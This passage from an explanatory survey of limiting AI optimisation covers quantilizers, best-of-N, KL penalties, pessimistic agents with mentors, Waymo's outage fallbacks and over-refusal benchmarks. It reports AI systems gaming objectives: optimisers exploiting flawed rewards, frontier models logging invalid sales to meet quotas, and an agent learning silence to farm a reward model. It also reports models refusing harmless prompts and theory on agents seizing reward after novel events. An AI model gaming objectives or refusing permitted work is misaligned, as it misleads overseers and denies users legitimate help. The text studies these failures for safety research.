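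- If I can be arbitrarily bad but never better than some limit c, a quantilizer has the best guarantee, E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q. The last term allows for hidden benefits in the demonstrations that the quantilizer may lose.
- If I can be arbitrarily good but never worse than −c, the best guarantee comes from either pure optimisation or pure imitation. For instance, if Joint's hidden loss is at most 3, always playing Joint guarantees 6 a day.
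- If I has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation guarantees anything.

In Taylor's original setting, c = 0, so hidden effects can only be harmful. In an accompanying post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey doubts that this setting fits a fully general, autonomous agent, whose actions could bring enormous benefits or harms. It might fit a narrower task if a small improvement on human performance is enough and people put everything important into either the objective or the demonstrations.

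A common alternative is to score each action on reward and similarity to the demonstrations, then pick the one with the highest total. Carey points out that this usually leads to one fixed action. When the range of actions is continuous, any single action has zero probability under D, so nothing limits its hidden harm.

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed objectives. In the first, a car in a valley had to reach a finish line quickly, but its stated reward was how far right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but its reward was how far it leaned forward. The third was a pinball video game with the usual score, but the designer didn't want the player to trap the ball between two bumpers and collect points indefinitely. Carey had recordings of people playing the tasks 901, 3,835 and 380 times, respectively. To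 build a quantilizer, he ranked the recordings by stated reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction.

The optimisers gamed all three objectives. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. The quantilizers got a higher true score than the optimisers every time. The hopping robot did substantially better with q = 0.01 than with plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

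The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines is too generous, since one of those baselines is imitation. The results also didn't match the theory well. Pinball was the only task with a guarantee, but quantilization succeeded most clearly with the hopping robot. One likely reason is that the networks only approximated the quantilizer. They learned from samples of human play, and the top tenth of 380 pinball games is only 38 games.

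### Best-of-N sampling

Language models made the idea practical, because a trained model can serve as the base distribution and a program can sample from it with little compute. Best-of-N sampling satisfies the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. A response can be selected only if it is among the N draws, so its probability of being selected is at most N times its probability in a single draw.

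Best-of-N and the quantilizer give different results, even with the same cap. If the agent in the daily choice draws ten actions from the base distribution, which plays Joint 1% of the time, and keeps the best, it plays Joint 9.6% of the time, against 10% for the quantilizer. With 100 draws, the figures are 63% and 100%. This agrees with Taylor's theorem that no rule with the same cap can have a higher stated value than the quantilizer. But best-of-N is simpler to run, and companies can train a model to imitate its results. *BOND* (2024) does this with rank estimates like those of Schweisthal and colleagues, which needed only a limited number of extra samples.

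Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed what happens when the scoring program is imperfect. Let ε be its typical error on the base model's responses (the square root of the mean squared error). Let C be the coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y)/D(y) over responses y drawn from a good policy π* that the agent hopes to match. For "always Joint" with a 1% base distribution, C is 100. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

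C/N + ε√N

The first term falls as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, but the second rises because the risk of picking an overrated one also grows. The best N is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), but a designer usually knows neither C nor ε. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method of choosing among sampled responses can guarantee a regret below about a quarter of ε√C. If Joint were a one-in-a-million action instead of one-in-a-hundred, the program's error would have to be 100 times smaller to allow the same guarantee.

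Under certain conditions, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger, according to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025). It may only rise, only fall, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A designer who can measure true quality on a test set could therefore raise N until quality starts to drop. This works for school mathematics, where someone can check the answers, but it helps little with harms nobody has thought to measure.

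### KL penalties

Developers more often limit optimisation during training, with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

KL(π ‖ D) = Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / D(y) )

This is the average, over the trained model's own responses, of how much more likely each has become on a logarithmic scale. Its unit is the nat. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence. As *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the optimal policy tilts the base model exponentially:

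π(y) ∝ D(y) exp( R(y)/β )

The exponential makes the result sensitive to β. With β = 2 and a partner who comes nine days in ten, the agent plays Joint on 11% of days. If the designer halves β to 1, the share rises to 60%.

A quantilizer's KL divergence from the base distribution D is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats at q = 0.1. A quantilizer also makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under D. A limit on KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because it restricts only the average log ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose a disastrous action has a one-in-a-million probability under D and the objective rates it very highly. A 0.1-quantilizer takes that action at most once in 100,000 times, but an agent limited only to a KL divergence of 2.3 nats can take it about 20% of the time.

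One way to bring back a cap is to change the reward. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) rewards each response by the fraction of the base model's responses that score lower. Only the top 23% of responses become more likely with β = 0.1, the top 5% with β = 0.01, and about the top 1% with β = 0.001. Since this reward cannot exceed 1, the exponential formula implies that no response becomes more than about 1/β times as likely, which is the cap of a quantilizer with q = β.

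Huang and colleagues replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence, which penalises large ratios much more heavily. The optimal policy then increases a response's probability in proportion to its score above some threshold, rather than exponentially. In the daily choice, β = 0.5 gives 11% Joint under this penalty, and halving β raises the share only to 21%. Huang and colleagues prove that the method reaches the best possible regret, up to a constant, if the designer sets β well. For any fixed β, its guarantee does not get worse as N grows, and in their tests on school mathematics its accuracy held steady, unlike that of best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves, for a simplified model with normally distributed responses, that a pessimistic selection rule can do strictly better than best-of-N.

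### When the base distribution is only a model of trusted behaviour

All of these bounds compare the agent with the base model. If people are the trusted party, the base model is only an imitation of them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping an agent close to the imitation does not keep it close to the people.

In the simplest case, there is one action that people never take. An imitation model trained on limited data gives this action a small probability because the data don't rule it out. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

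Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any hypothesis that has predicted people well so far. There is a variant that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts reward-maximising behaviour.
2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the variant's program is only slightly longer, so its initial weight is only slightly lower.
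3. No past data can count against the variant, since it has made the same predictions as the original.
4. Once the event happens, the imitator therefore gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability that is not very small, and an agent can switch to it at a low cost in KL divergence.

The penalty does not depend directly on how much data the imitator has. More data only reduces the number of simple events that have never happened before, and new ones keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues note that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions despite their enormous datasets.

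To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base model, Mixtral-8x7B (a language model released in 2023), also wrote the student's lines. A separate program rated how positive the student's replies sounded, and the agent earned more reward for higher ratings. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a transcript of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

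The agent learned to say nothing. If the student also said nothing, the program rated the empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used most of its budget early to establish the silence. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the untrained base model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

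A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 1/22,000, although it looks strict when spread over 256 tokens, at 0.04 nats each. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student in this way, so the agent was probably further from real teachers than from the model of them. They advise developers to watch the total divergence over a conversation rather than the divergence per token.

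The experiment supports the theory's claim that an agent can reach simple behaviour with only a small departure from trusted behaviour. It does not show an agent waiting for a new event and then seizing control of its reward, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show that failure precisely. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, applied to whole conversations, would have made silent conversations at most ten times as likely as under Mixtral, so a modest hard cap on the increase in likelihood might have prevented this particular result.

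The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model predicts Joint 1% of the time and another 3%, and both predict Solo otherwise. The imitator then chooses Joint 1% of the time and Solo 97%, and asks a person for help the remaining 2%. If the correct model is in the set, an agent within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model, even approximately, and an agent that relies on it will sometimes have to wait for a person to answer.

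### Is the performance cost too high?

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) briefly reject quantilizers in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to safety. They predict, without measurements, that a quantilizer would significantly reduce performance because it restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly, on harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. They therefore do not expect the protection to be worth the lost performance. They acknowledge that developers have not tested most methods of limiting optimisation in frontier systems, and they call for more experiments.

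*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, though it is not a direct reply. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once someone optimises it hard enough. Maier and colleagues argue that errors in both the objective and the training are unavoidable, and that nobody can find in advance the point at which the measure will fail, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. But if that point is unknown, so is the right place for the limit, and they do not address the downsides of having one.

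How much performance the cap sacrifices depends heavily on the task. In the simplified model of *From Curiosity to Caution*, a perfect judge who picks the best of N responses gains about 1.5 standard deviations of quality at N = 10, 2.5 at N = 100 and 3.2 at N = 1,000. Each tenfold loosening of the cap adds less quality than the one before, so a moderate limit gives up little. With an imperfect judge, a limit can even raise true performance, as the results on best-of-N show. But DeepMind's objection is most convincing for tasks whose solutions almost never appear in the base distribution, such as new mathematical proofs. There, as with the one-in-a-million Joint, the agent needs an extremely loose cap to succeed at all.

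Recent models still show the problem that quantilizers address. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models eight tasks in which an unintended action would score highly, such as logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. Every frontier model they tested took the unintended action at least some of the time on most of the tasks. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with additional reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor. Telling a model not to exploit a particular flaw, or letting it give up on the task, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero. They did not test a quantilizer. The *Quantilization* reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical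 tool than a practical design.

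## The four guarantees compared, and how each can stop an agent from learning

Each of the four designs sets its floor against a different standard, and each floor depends on an assumption that may be false. The last column of the table describes agents whose partner in fact comes nine days in ten.

| Design | Standard for the floor | What voids it | What sets the caution | Behaviour in the daily choice |
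|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Markov decision process | Worst model in the uncertainty set | The true model lies outside the set | Width of the set | Solo after three successes in three trials |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | Worst case under each true law | The environment breaks every law the agent considers | Choice of laws, and their weights if they have any | Solo if its only law is "anything may happen"; a trial of Joint if "at least 80%" has enough weight |
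| Safe policy improvement (SPIBB) | Value of the baseline policy, less a margin | The environment has changed since the baseline produced the records | Number of trials an action needs | Joint on 1% of days, like the baseline, until there have been 50 trials |
| Quantilizer | Average hidden harm of the base distribution, times 1/q | Trusted behaviour does more hidden harm than the designer thinks | The fraction q | Joint on 10% of days at q = 0.1, if the base distribution plays it on 1% |

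Experience exposes some of these false assumptions sooner than others. A robust planner that plays Joint because it has wrongly ruled out every p below 0.5 will soon see too many absences to fit that assumption. A quantilizer gets no such warning, because its objective leaves out the harm. An agent that underrates an action may never take it and so may never discover the mistake.

### Pessimism that never meets the evidence

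In the earlier calculations, the robust planner could watch its partner on days when it worked alone. Suppose instead that only Joint days reveal whether he came. The designer makes the planner play Joint for three days, and the partner comes every time. The planner then takes over:

1. On day 4, the Hoeffding lower bound on p is 0.29. Joint has a guaranteed value of 2.9, so the planner picks Solo.
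2. Solo yields 4, as expected, and the planner learns nothing about its partner.
3. On day 5, the record is still three successes in three trials. The bound and the choice are therefore the same as on day 4, and they stay the same on every later day.

The planner loses 5 a day forever, although two more successes would have raised the bound to 0.45 and made it switch. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because maximin evaluates each extra trial as if p were 0.29, and at that value a trial loses 1.1 on average.

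An agent that overrates Joint corrects its estimate, because it plays Joint and sees the absences. Some learning rules are deliberately optimistic for this reason. The upper confidence bound rule, for example, picks the action with the highest value consistent with the data. After three successes, that value is 10 for Joint, so the agent keeps playing Joint until absences lower its value below another action's. In ordinary bandits, the regret of such a rule grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

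A designer who wants to keep the robust planner could give it a longer trial period, but five days is not enough. If the partner comes nine days in ten, the chance of at least one absence in those five days is 41%, and the planner then plays Solo for good. Even after five successes, an absence on either of the next two days also makes it switch to Solo permanently. In total, the planner gets stuck about 53% of the time. Ten days of forced trials reduce this to about 11%, but the planner then loses 40 instead of 20 if the partner never comes.

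A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose Joint up to ten times as often as it would by sampling from its base distribution, but this limit doesn't rise when the results are good.

The designer could loosen the cap by retraining the base distribution on the quantilizer's own behaviour. Joint's share of the base distribution would rise from 1% to 10%, and the next quantilizer would play it every day. However, the two caps multiply, so hidden harm could now reach 100 times that of the original trusted behaviour. The designer could not tell from the stated rewards collected in the meantime whether that harm is real.

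### Ambiguity and the incentive to explore

Economists usually call Knightian uncertainty "ambiguity". Zimper and Ma, in *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity*, build a model in which ambiguity can persist, but they note that in the existing models of learning with several priors, someone who keeps drawing from one urn eventually learns the truth. The robust planner stays ignorant because it stops drawing. Beliefs are called self-confirming when they persist because acting on them prevents the agent from testing them. Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues (2019), in *Learning and self-confirming long-run biases*, study an ambiguity-averse decision-maker who faces the same problem repeatedly.

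The Gittins index of an untested arm is the sure payment per round that an agent would consider just as good as the arm, given that it can drop the arm at any time. A Bayesian who starts with every p equally likely expects 5 from a single day of Joint. With γ = 0.9, the index is about 7, because the agent will repeat Joint only if it goes well. For an agent that takes the worst case over every fixed p from 0.29 upwards, the index is only 2.9, which includes no reward for learning because there is nothing useful to learn in that worst case.

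*The K-armed bandit problem with multiple priors* (Li, 2019) extends the Gittins index to agents with several priors. The incentive to experiment with an arm falls as that arm becomes more ambiguous and rises as the other arms become more ambiguous. Anderson (2012) likewise shows that ambiguity-averse agents have lower than optimal Gittins indexes, so they appear to undervalue what they could learn by experimenting.

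In Pourbabaee (2021), *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, an agent divides its effort between a safe project with a known return and a new one whose return is either high or low. The agent has an ordinary prior over the two returns but does not know the distribution of the noise in its observations. An imagined Nature picks the worst noise distribution, subject to a penalty for departing from a benchmark. The agent does best to stay with the new project while the probability of a high return is above a threshold. This threshold rises with aversion to ambiguity, so a more averse agent gives up on the new project sooner.

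A two-period example illustrates the size of this effect. The safe project returns 1, and the new one returns 0 or 2, plus noise that averages either −0.5 or 0.5. In the last period the agent assumes the worse case, −0.5, so it chooses the new project only if the probability of a high return is above 0.75. If it knew that the noise averaged zero, the threshold would be 0.5.

Pourbabaee also adds an expert who supplies unambiguous information about the new project. This raises the threshold further, presumably because the agent can learn about the project without working on it. The expert is most valuable when the agent would otherwise choose the new project on weak evidence. A higher threshold therefore doesn't always mean that an agent has stopped learning.

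### When a maximin agent turns down free information

Some maximin agents would give up some of their payoff to avoid evidence. Suppose the agent knows that its partner comes with probability 0.5, so it plays Joint and earns an average of 5 a day. Each morning a neighbour offers a free forecast of whether the partner will come. The agent knows that the two forecasts are equally common and equally accurate, but their accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

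The forecast's accuracy is unknown, so the chance that he comes could be 0 whether the forecast is "he will come" or "he won't come". An agent that updates each model separately and then applies maximin therefore plays Solo after either forecast and earns 4. It can foresee this, so it would give up as much as 1 a day to avoid hearing the forecast. If it knew the forecast was perfect, it would want to hear it, because it could then earn an average of 7.

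This is the same kind of reversal as with Ellsberg's urn, and the infra-Bayesian update also prevents it. After "he will come", the agent still counts what it would have earned by playing Joint after the other forecast. Joint then totals 5 whatever the forecast's accuracy, while switching to Solo could lower the total to 2, so the agent keeps playing Joint. An agent that evaluates whole plans never loses by hearing free news, since it can always plan to ignore it.

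A rectangular planner also avoids the reversal, but it gives up more to do so. Its uncertainty set lets the accuracy of one forecast vary independently of the other's, so the set includes a partner who never comes, whichever forecast is given. If the planner knows it will hear a forecast, it chooses Solo beforehand.

Consistent updating still does not make an agent look for evidence, as the trap bandit of Aryal and colleagues showed.

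### When exploration is the mistake

Designers can't safely force an agent to explore if its environment contains traps, which are situations from which the agent can no longer reach a high value. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example with two environments. In the first, the agent earns 1 a round as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it earns nothing from then on. In the second, the two actions are swapped.

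An agent that takes action a first with probability x loses an average of (1 − x)T over T rounds in the first environment and xT in the second, so it loses at least T/2 in one of them. No learning rule can do better than a coin toss, because the agent has no evidence before its first action, and that action may be fatal.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Standard guarantees avoid it by assuming that the agent can recover from any error or that someone periodically resets the agent. Others measure regret from the agent's current state, so an agent in Hell has zero regret because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for this kind of guarantee in broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

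A trap can also change the daily choice. Suppose the first no-show on a Joint day bankrupts the agent, so that it earns nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, Joint forever is worth 10p/(1 − 0.9p), compared with 40 for Solo, so the threshold for p rises from 0.4 to about 0.87. Even with the exact binomial bound, the agent would need 22 successes in a row to be 95% confident that p is above 0.87. If its partner shows up nine days in ten, it has a 10% chance of doing so before going bankrupt.

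Robust planning doesn't remove this difficulty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that the usual methods assume the agent roughly knows the transition probabilities in every state. To learn them, the agent would have to visit the failure states that a robust policy should avoid.

### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent can learn about a dangerous action without taking the risk if someone else shows it what to do. Cohen and Hutter describe an idealised agent that assigns a probability to each possible world on a list. It selects the most probable worlds until their total probability exceeds a fraction β, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst case across those worlds. At any step it can instead let a mentor act. The mentor may be a person or a policy that the designer already knows to be safe.

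To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs, and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

For example, an agent that can guarantee 4 a day from Solo might draw a world with p = 0.9 and a mentor who always plays Joint. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the margin is equally likely to be anything up to 2, the agent asks the mentor a quarter of the time. When the mentor does play Joint, the agent gets evidence it would have been too cautious to collect itself.

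The proofs don't require the mentor to have any special knowledge, but they guarantee only that the agent's policy will, in the long run, be worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent may do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter give no rate for these results, and they note that traps make general regret bounds impossible.

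Their main safety result is that, for any event a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The proof uses a variant of the true world that is identical until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever after. Before the event, no observation can count against this variant. If β is high enough, the variant stays in the agent's set, and any action that would cause the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either does something else or asks the mentor.

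A hypothesis that changes only after an unprecedented event was also central to Cohen, Bengio and colleagues' argument against KL penalties. In that argument, the hypothesis gave an imitator a dangerous action to copy, but here it deters a dangerous action.

The chance that the protection fails is at most (1 − β) divided by the variant's prior weight. If that weight is 0.001, β must exceed 0.99995 to keep this bound below 5%. A long initial period when the mentor makes every choice would help, because it raises the weight of the true world and, with it, the weight of the variant. The designer never has to describe the catastrophe, which is an advantage over a list of forbidden actions. But the result also applies to good events, so if nobody has ever played Joint, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will leave the first attempt to its mentor.

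Cohen and Hutter prefer a mentor who acts over a supervisor who watches and intervenes. A supervisor might not recognise that an agent has begun a complicated sequence of actions that ends in disaster, even though people might never stumble into that sequence themselves.

### Delegation with a regret bound

Kosoy assumes more about the helper and gets a stronger result. The helper, called the advisor, must never enter a trap and, in every state, must have at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action. An advisor who always plays Solo is safe but doesn't qualify if Joint is better.

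The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's policy. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, draw a hypothesis at random according to current beliefs and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise let the advisor act.
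3. Update the beliefs after every step, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

In the two-environment example, a single delegation is enough. The advisor avoids the fatal action, and the agent sees which one that is.

With a planning horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, total regret grows no faster than the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations no faster than the horizon to the power 1/4. If the horizon becomes 16 times as long, the bound on delegations doubles and the bound on average regret per round halves. Regret here is measured against the best policy for the environment, whereas the previous design used the mentor's performance as the standard. The agent can therefore far outperform an advisor who only occasionally takes the best action.

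Both bounds also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so they are weak when there are many hypotheses. The proof covers only finite numbers of states and actions. The designer has to choose the discount factor in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

Real environments rarely repeat a state exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that sees a new input each round and must keep its total risk of catastrophe low. The paper first proves that this is impossible in general if the agent asks a mentor for help in only a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero. On some problems, such an agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

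The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. The agent can't use the mentor's actions in one section to learn what is safe in another. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions to the mentor. In one version of the construction, each wrong guess has at most a one in 20,000 chance of causing catastrophe. But the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is less than one in 70,000.

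Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The policy must also generalise locally, meaning that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry about the same risk of cancer.

The agent uses a standard learning rule to predict what the mentor would do. It then looks for a similar past situation in which it asked and the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. The learning rule limits how often the agent is wrong, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each error can be. As the number of rounds T grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks goes to zero, and so does its total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor.

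The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, although the agent never observes its rewards. The bounds on regret and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions describing a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent at this bound would ask questions in about 3% of a million rounds when n = 1, and in about 53% when n = 10. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could improve them.

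The method also needs a reliable measure of similarity. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it won't ask. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is still a major open problem in machine learning, so this may be the hardest assumption to meet in practice.

### What a mentor cannot supply

An agent that only has to match its mentor can end up as cautious as the mentor. If the mentor always plays Solo, an agent that does the same has no regret as Plaut and colleagues measure it, even if it could earn 5 more a day. In this respect, the mentor is like SPIBB's baseline.

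The proofs also differ in what the agent must know about the world. Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's model classes contain both the true environment and the mentor's policy (realizability). Kosoy assumes that the true hypothesis is on a finite list. In the work of Plaut and colleagues, the agent doesn't need a model of the environment, but its policy class must contain the mentor's policy.

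Infra-Bayesianism relaxes realizability but doesn't by itself protect against traps. If an infra-Bayesian agent considers both of Kosoy's environments possible, its first action is still a gamble, however carefully it updates afterwards. The regret bounds for such agents mostly concern bandits or tasks that restart. A mentor could in principle supply the missing evidence, but the guarantees for asking one would then need new proofs that don't assume realizability.

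## When stopping or refusing is itself harmful

In the daily choice, the agent can always fall back on Solo, which yields 4 whatever the partner does. Real fallbacks are rarely so dependable. Under uncertainty, machines usually stop, wait for a person or refuse a request, and each of these can cause harm that the designer didn't account for.

### Why doing nothing is not neutral

Designers often give inaction a value of zero, as if it had no consequences. Suppose the agent's tools may be faulty, so that Solo could yield as little as −1 a day, and the agent can also do no work. If the designer scores idleness at 0, a maximin agent will stay idle. But if a contract fines the agent 3 for every idle day, idleness actually yields −3 a day, and Solo would have been the more cautious choice. Maximin would have picked Solo if the designer had included the fine, so the error is in the scoring rather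 than in the rule.

A fallback can also be safe at one moment and harmful at another. Suppose Joint takes all day and begins with taking a machine apart. In the morning, an agent that plays Solo instead is guaranteed a payoff of 4. By noon the machine is in pieces, and walking away would ruin it, for a payoff of −5, while staying yields 0 even if the partner never comes. The rule "stop when unsure" is therefore right only in the morning. A software agent faces the same problem if it halts after deleting an old database but before installing the new one.

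A bare rule to stop lacks two safeguards that other methods can provide. A robust planner can handle cases where stopping is harmful if its states record how far the job has got, because it then computes a worst case for stopping as well as for continuing. SPIBB takes only actions that the baseline sometimes takes, so it reaches only situations that the baseline also reaches and has some way of continuing from.

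The harm can be much greater when one event makes many agents fall back at the same time. Suppose each of 1,000 delivery robots spends 1% of its time stopped. If they stop independently, about ten are stopped at any moment, and the chance that more than 30 are stopped is below one in a million. If they all stop for the same reason, such as a lost phone signal, all 1,000 are stopped 1% of the time. Testing robots one at a time can't distinguish these cases, but if the obstruction grows with the square of the number of stopped robots, the shared cause makes the expected harm about 90 times as high.

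### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

Neither driverless taxis nor today's chatbots implement the four formal designs. They do show what fallbacks cost in use.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, stopped where they were or pulled over and put on their hazard lights throughout the city (Fortune, 2025). Fortune quotes a resident who counted five of them crowding the intersection outside his apartment. His Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Waymo announced a little after 7 p.m. that it had suspended its service, and said on Sunday afternoon that the cars were back (Mission Local, 2025).

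Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask for confirmation that their choice is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and some cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

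A simple model shows how a backlog like this can grow. Suppose there are 1,000 cars, and each asks for a check about once per hour of driving. A check takes one minute, so 25 staff can answer 1,500 an hour, and about 16 cars are waiting at any moment. If an outage makes each moving car ask three times an hour, the backlog grows until about 500 cars are standing still and the other 500 send requests only as fast as the staff can answer them. Each car that asks then waits about 20 minutes. Tripling how often each moving car asks has increased the number of stationary cars about thirtyfold. The proofs about asking a mentor for help avoid this problem because they assume the mentor always answers at once.

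The same event can also cut the agent off from its helper. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile phone networks as well as traffic lights. Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, so it is unclear how much they contributed. Axios warns that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block roads when they most need to be clear, such as during an earthquake, flood or fire.

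Some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. According to an analysis from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, staff may need to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. That may be difficult if the system, including its remote helpers, treats each car as independent.

Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the outage and the number of dead signals. This is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand and the city advised residents to stay home. But the company's statement doesn't include the number of stalled cars, so the figure of 7,000 successful crossings is hard to interpret. Even if only 1% of attempts had ended in a stall, about 70 crossings would have been blocked.

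Waymo's remedy was mostly to make the cars ask less often. It began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders. During the outage, it had already switched to a better fallback, telling the cars to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves.

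Later incidents had other shared causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed. A car can safely wait for a few minutes, but after several hours it may be unable to move.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after several cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they could not get through flooded streets. A car that declines to drive into floodwater is probably making the right choice, but it still needs somewhere to wait without blocking the road. Information about power cuts would not have helped the cars get through the water or find a place to wait. According to *Waymo is growing faster than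 ever. So are its glitches* (The Star, 2026), the company's expansion to 15 US cities keeps exposing its cars to situations they have no set response for.

### Measuring needless refusals

A language model's usual fallback is to refuse. Refusing a harmless request denies the user an answer without making anyone safer. Researchers call this over-refusal and measure it with safe prompts that look unsafe. For example, "How do I kill a process on my computer?" contains an alarming verb but asks for routine technical help. Replacing "a process on my computer" with "my neighbour" would make the request unsafe.

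The benchmark in *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, divided into 12 types. Each prompt carries a label for the words most likely to trigger a refusal. For some types, the researchers made the unsafe prompts by changing or removing whatever had made the originals safe. A model that refuses everything would do perfectly on the unsafe prompts and fail all the safe ones, so a useful test must report both errors:

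over-refusal rate = share of harmless prompts that the model refuses

harmful-compliance rate = share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates for 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them small and by now old. Other language models judged the answers. These are some of the results on one of their four benchmarks:

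| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (2025) | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The language model Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts, yet gave unsafe answers to more than one in ten harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused to help with a website for "debatable content, with a focus on freedom of speech". On another benchmark, its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such models react to surface signs of risk rather than to what the user wants.

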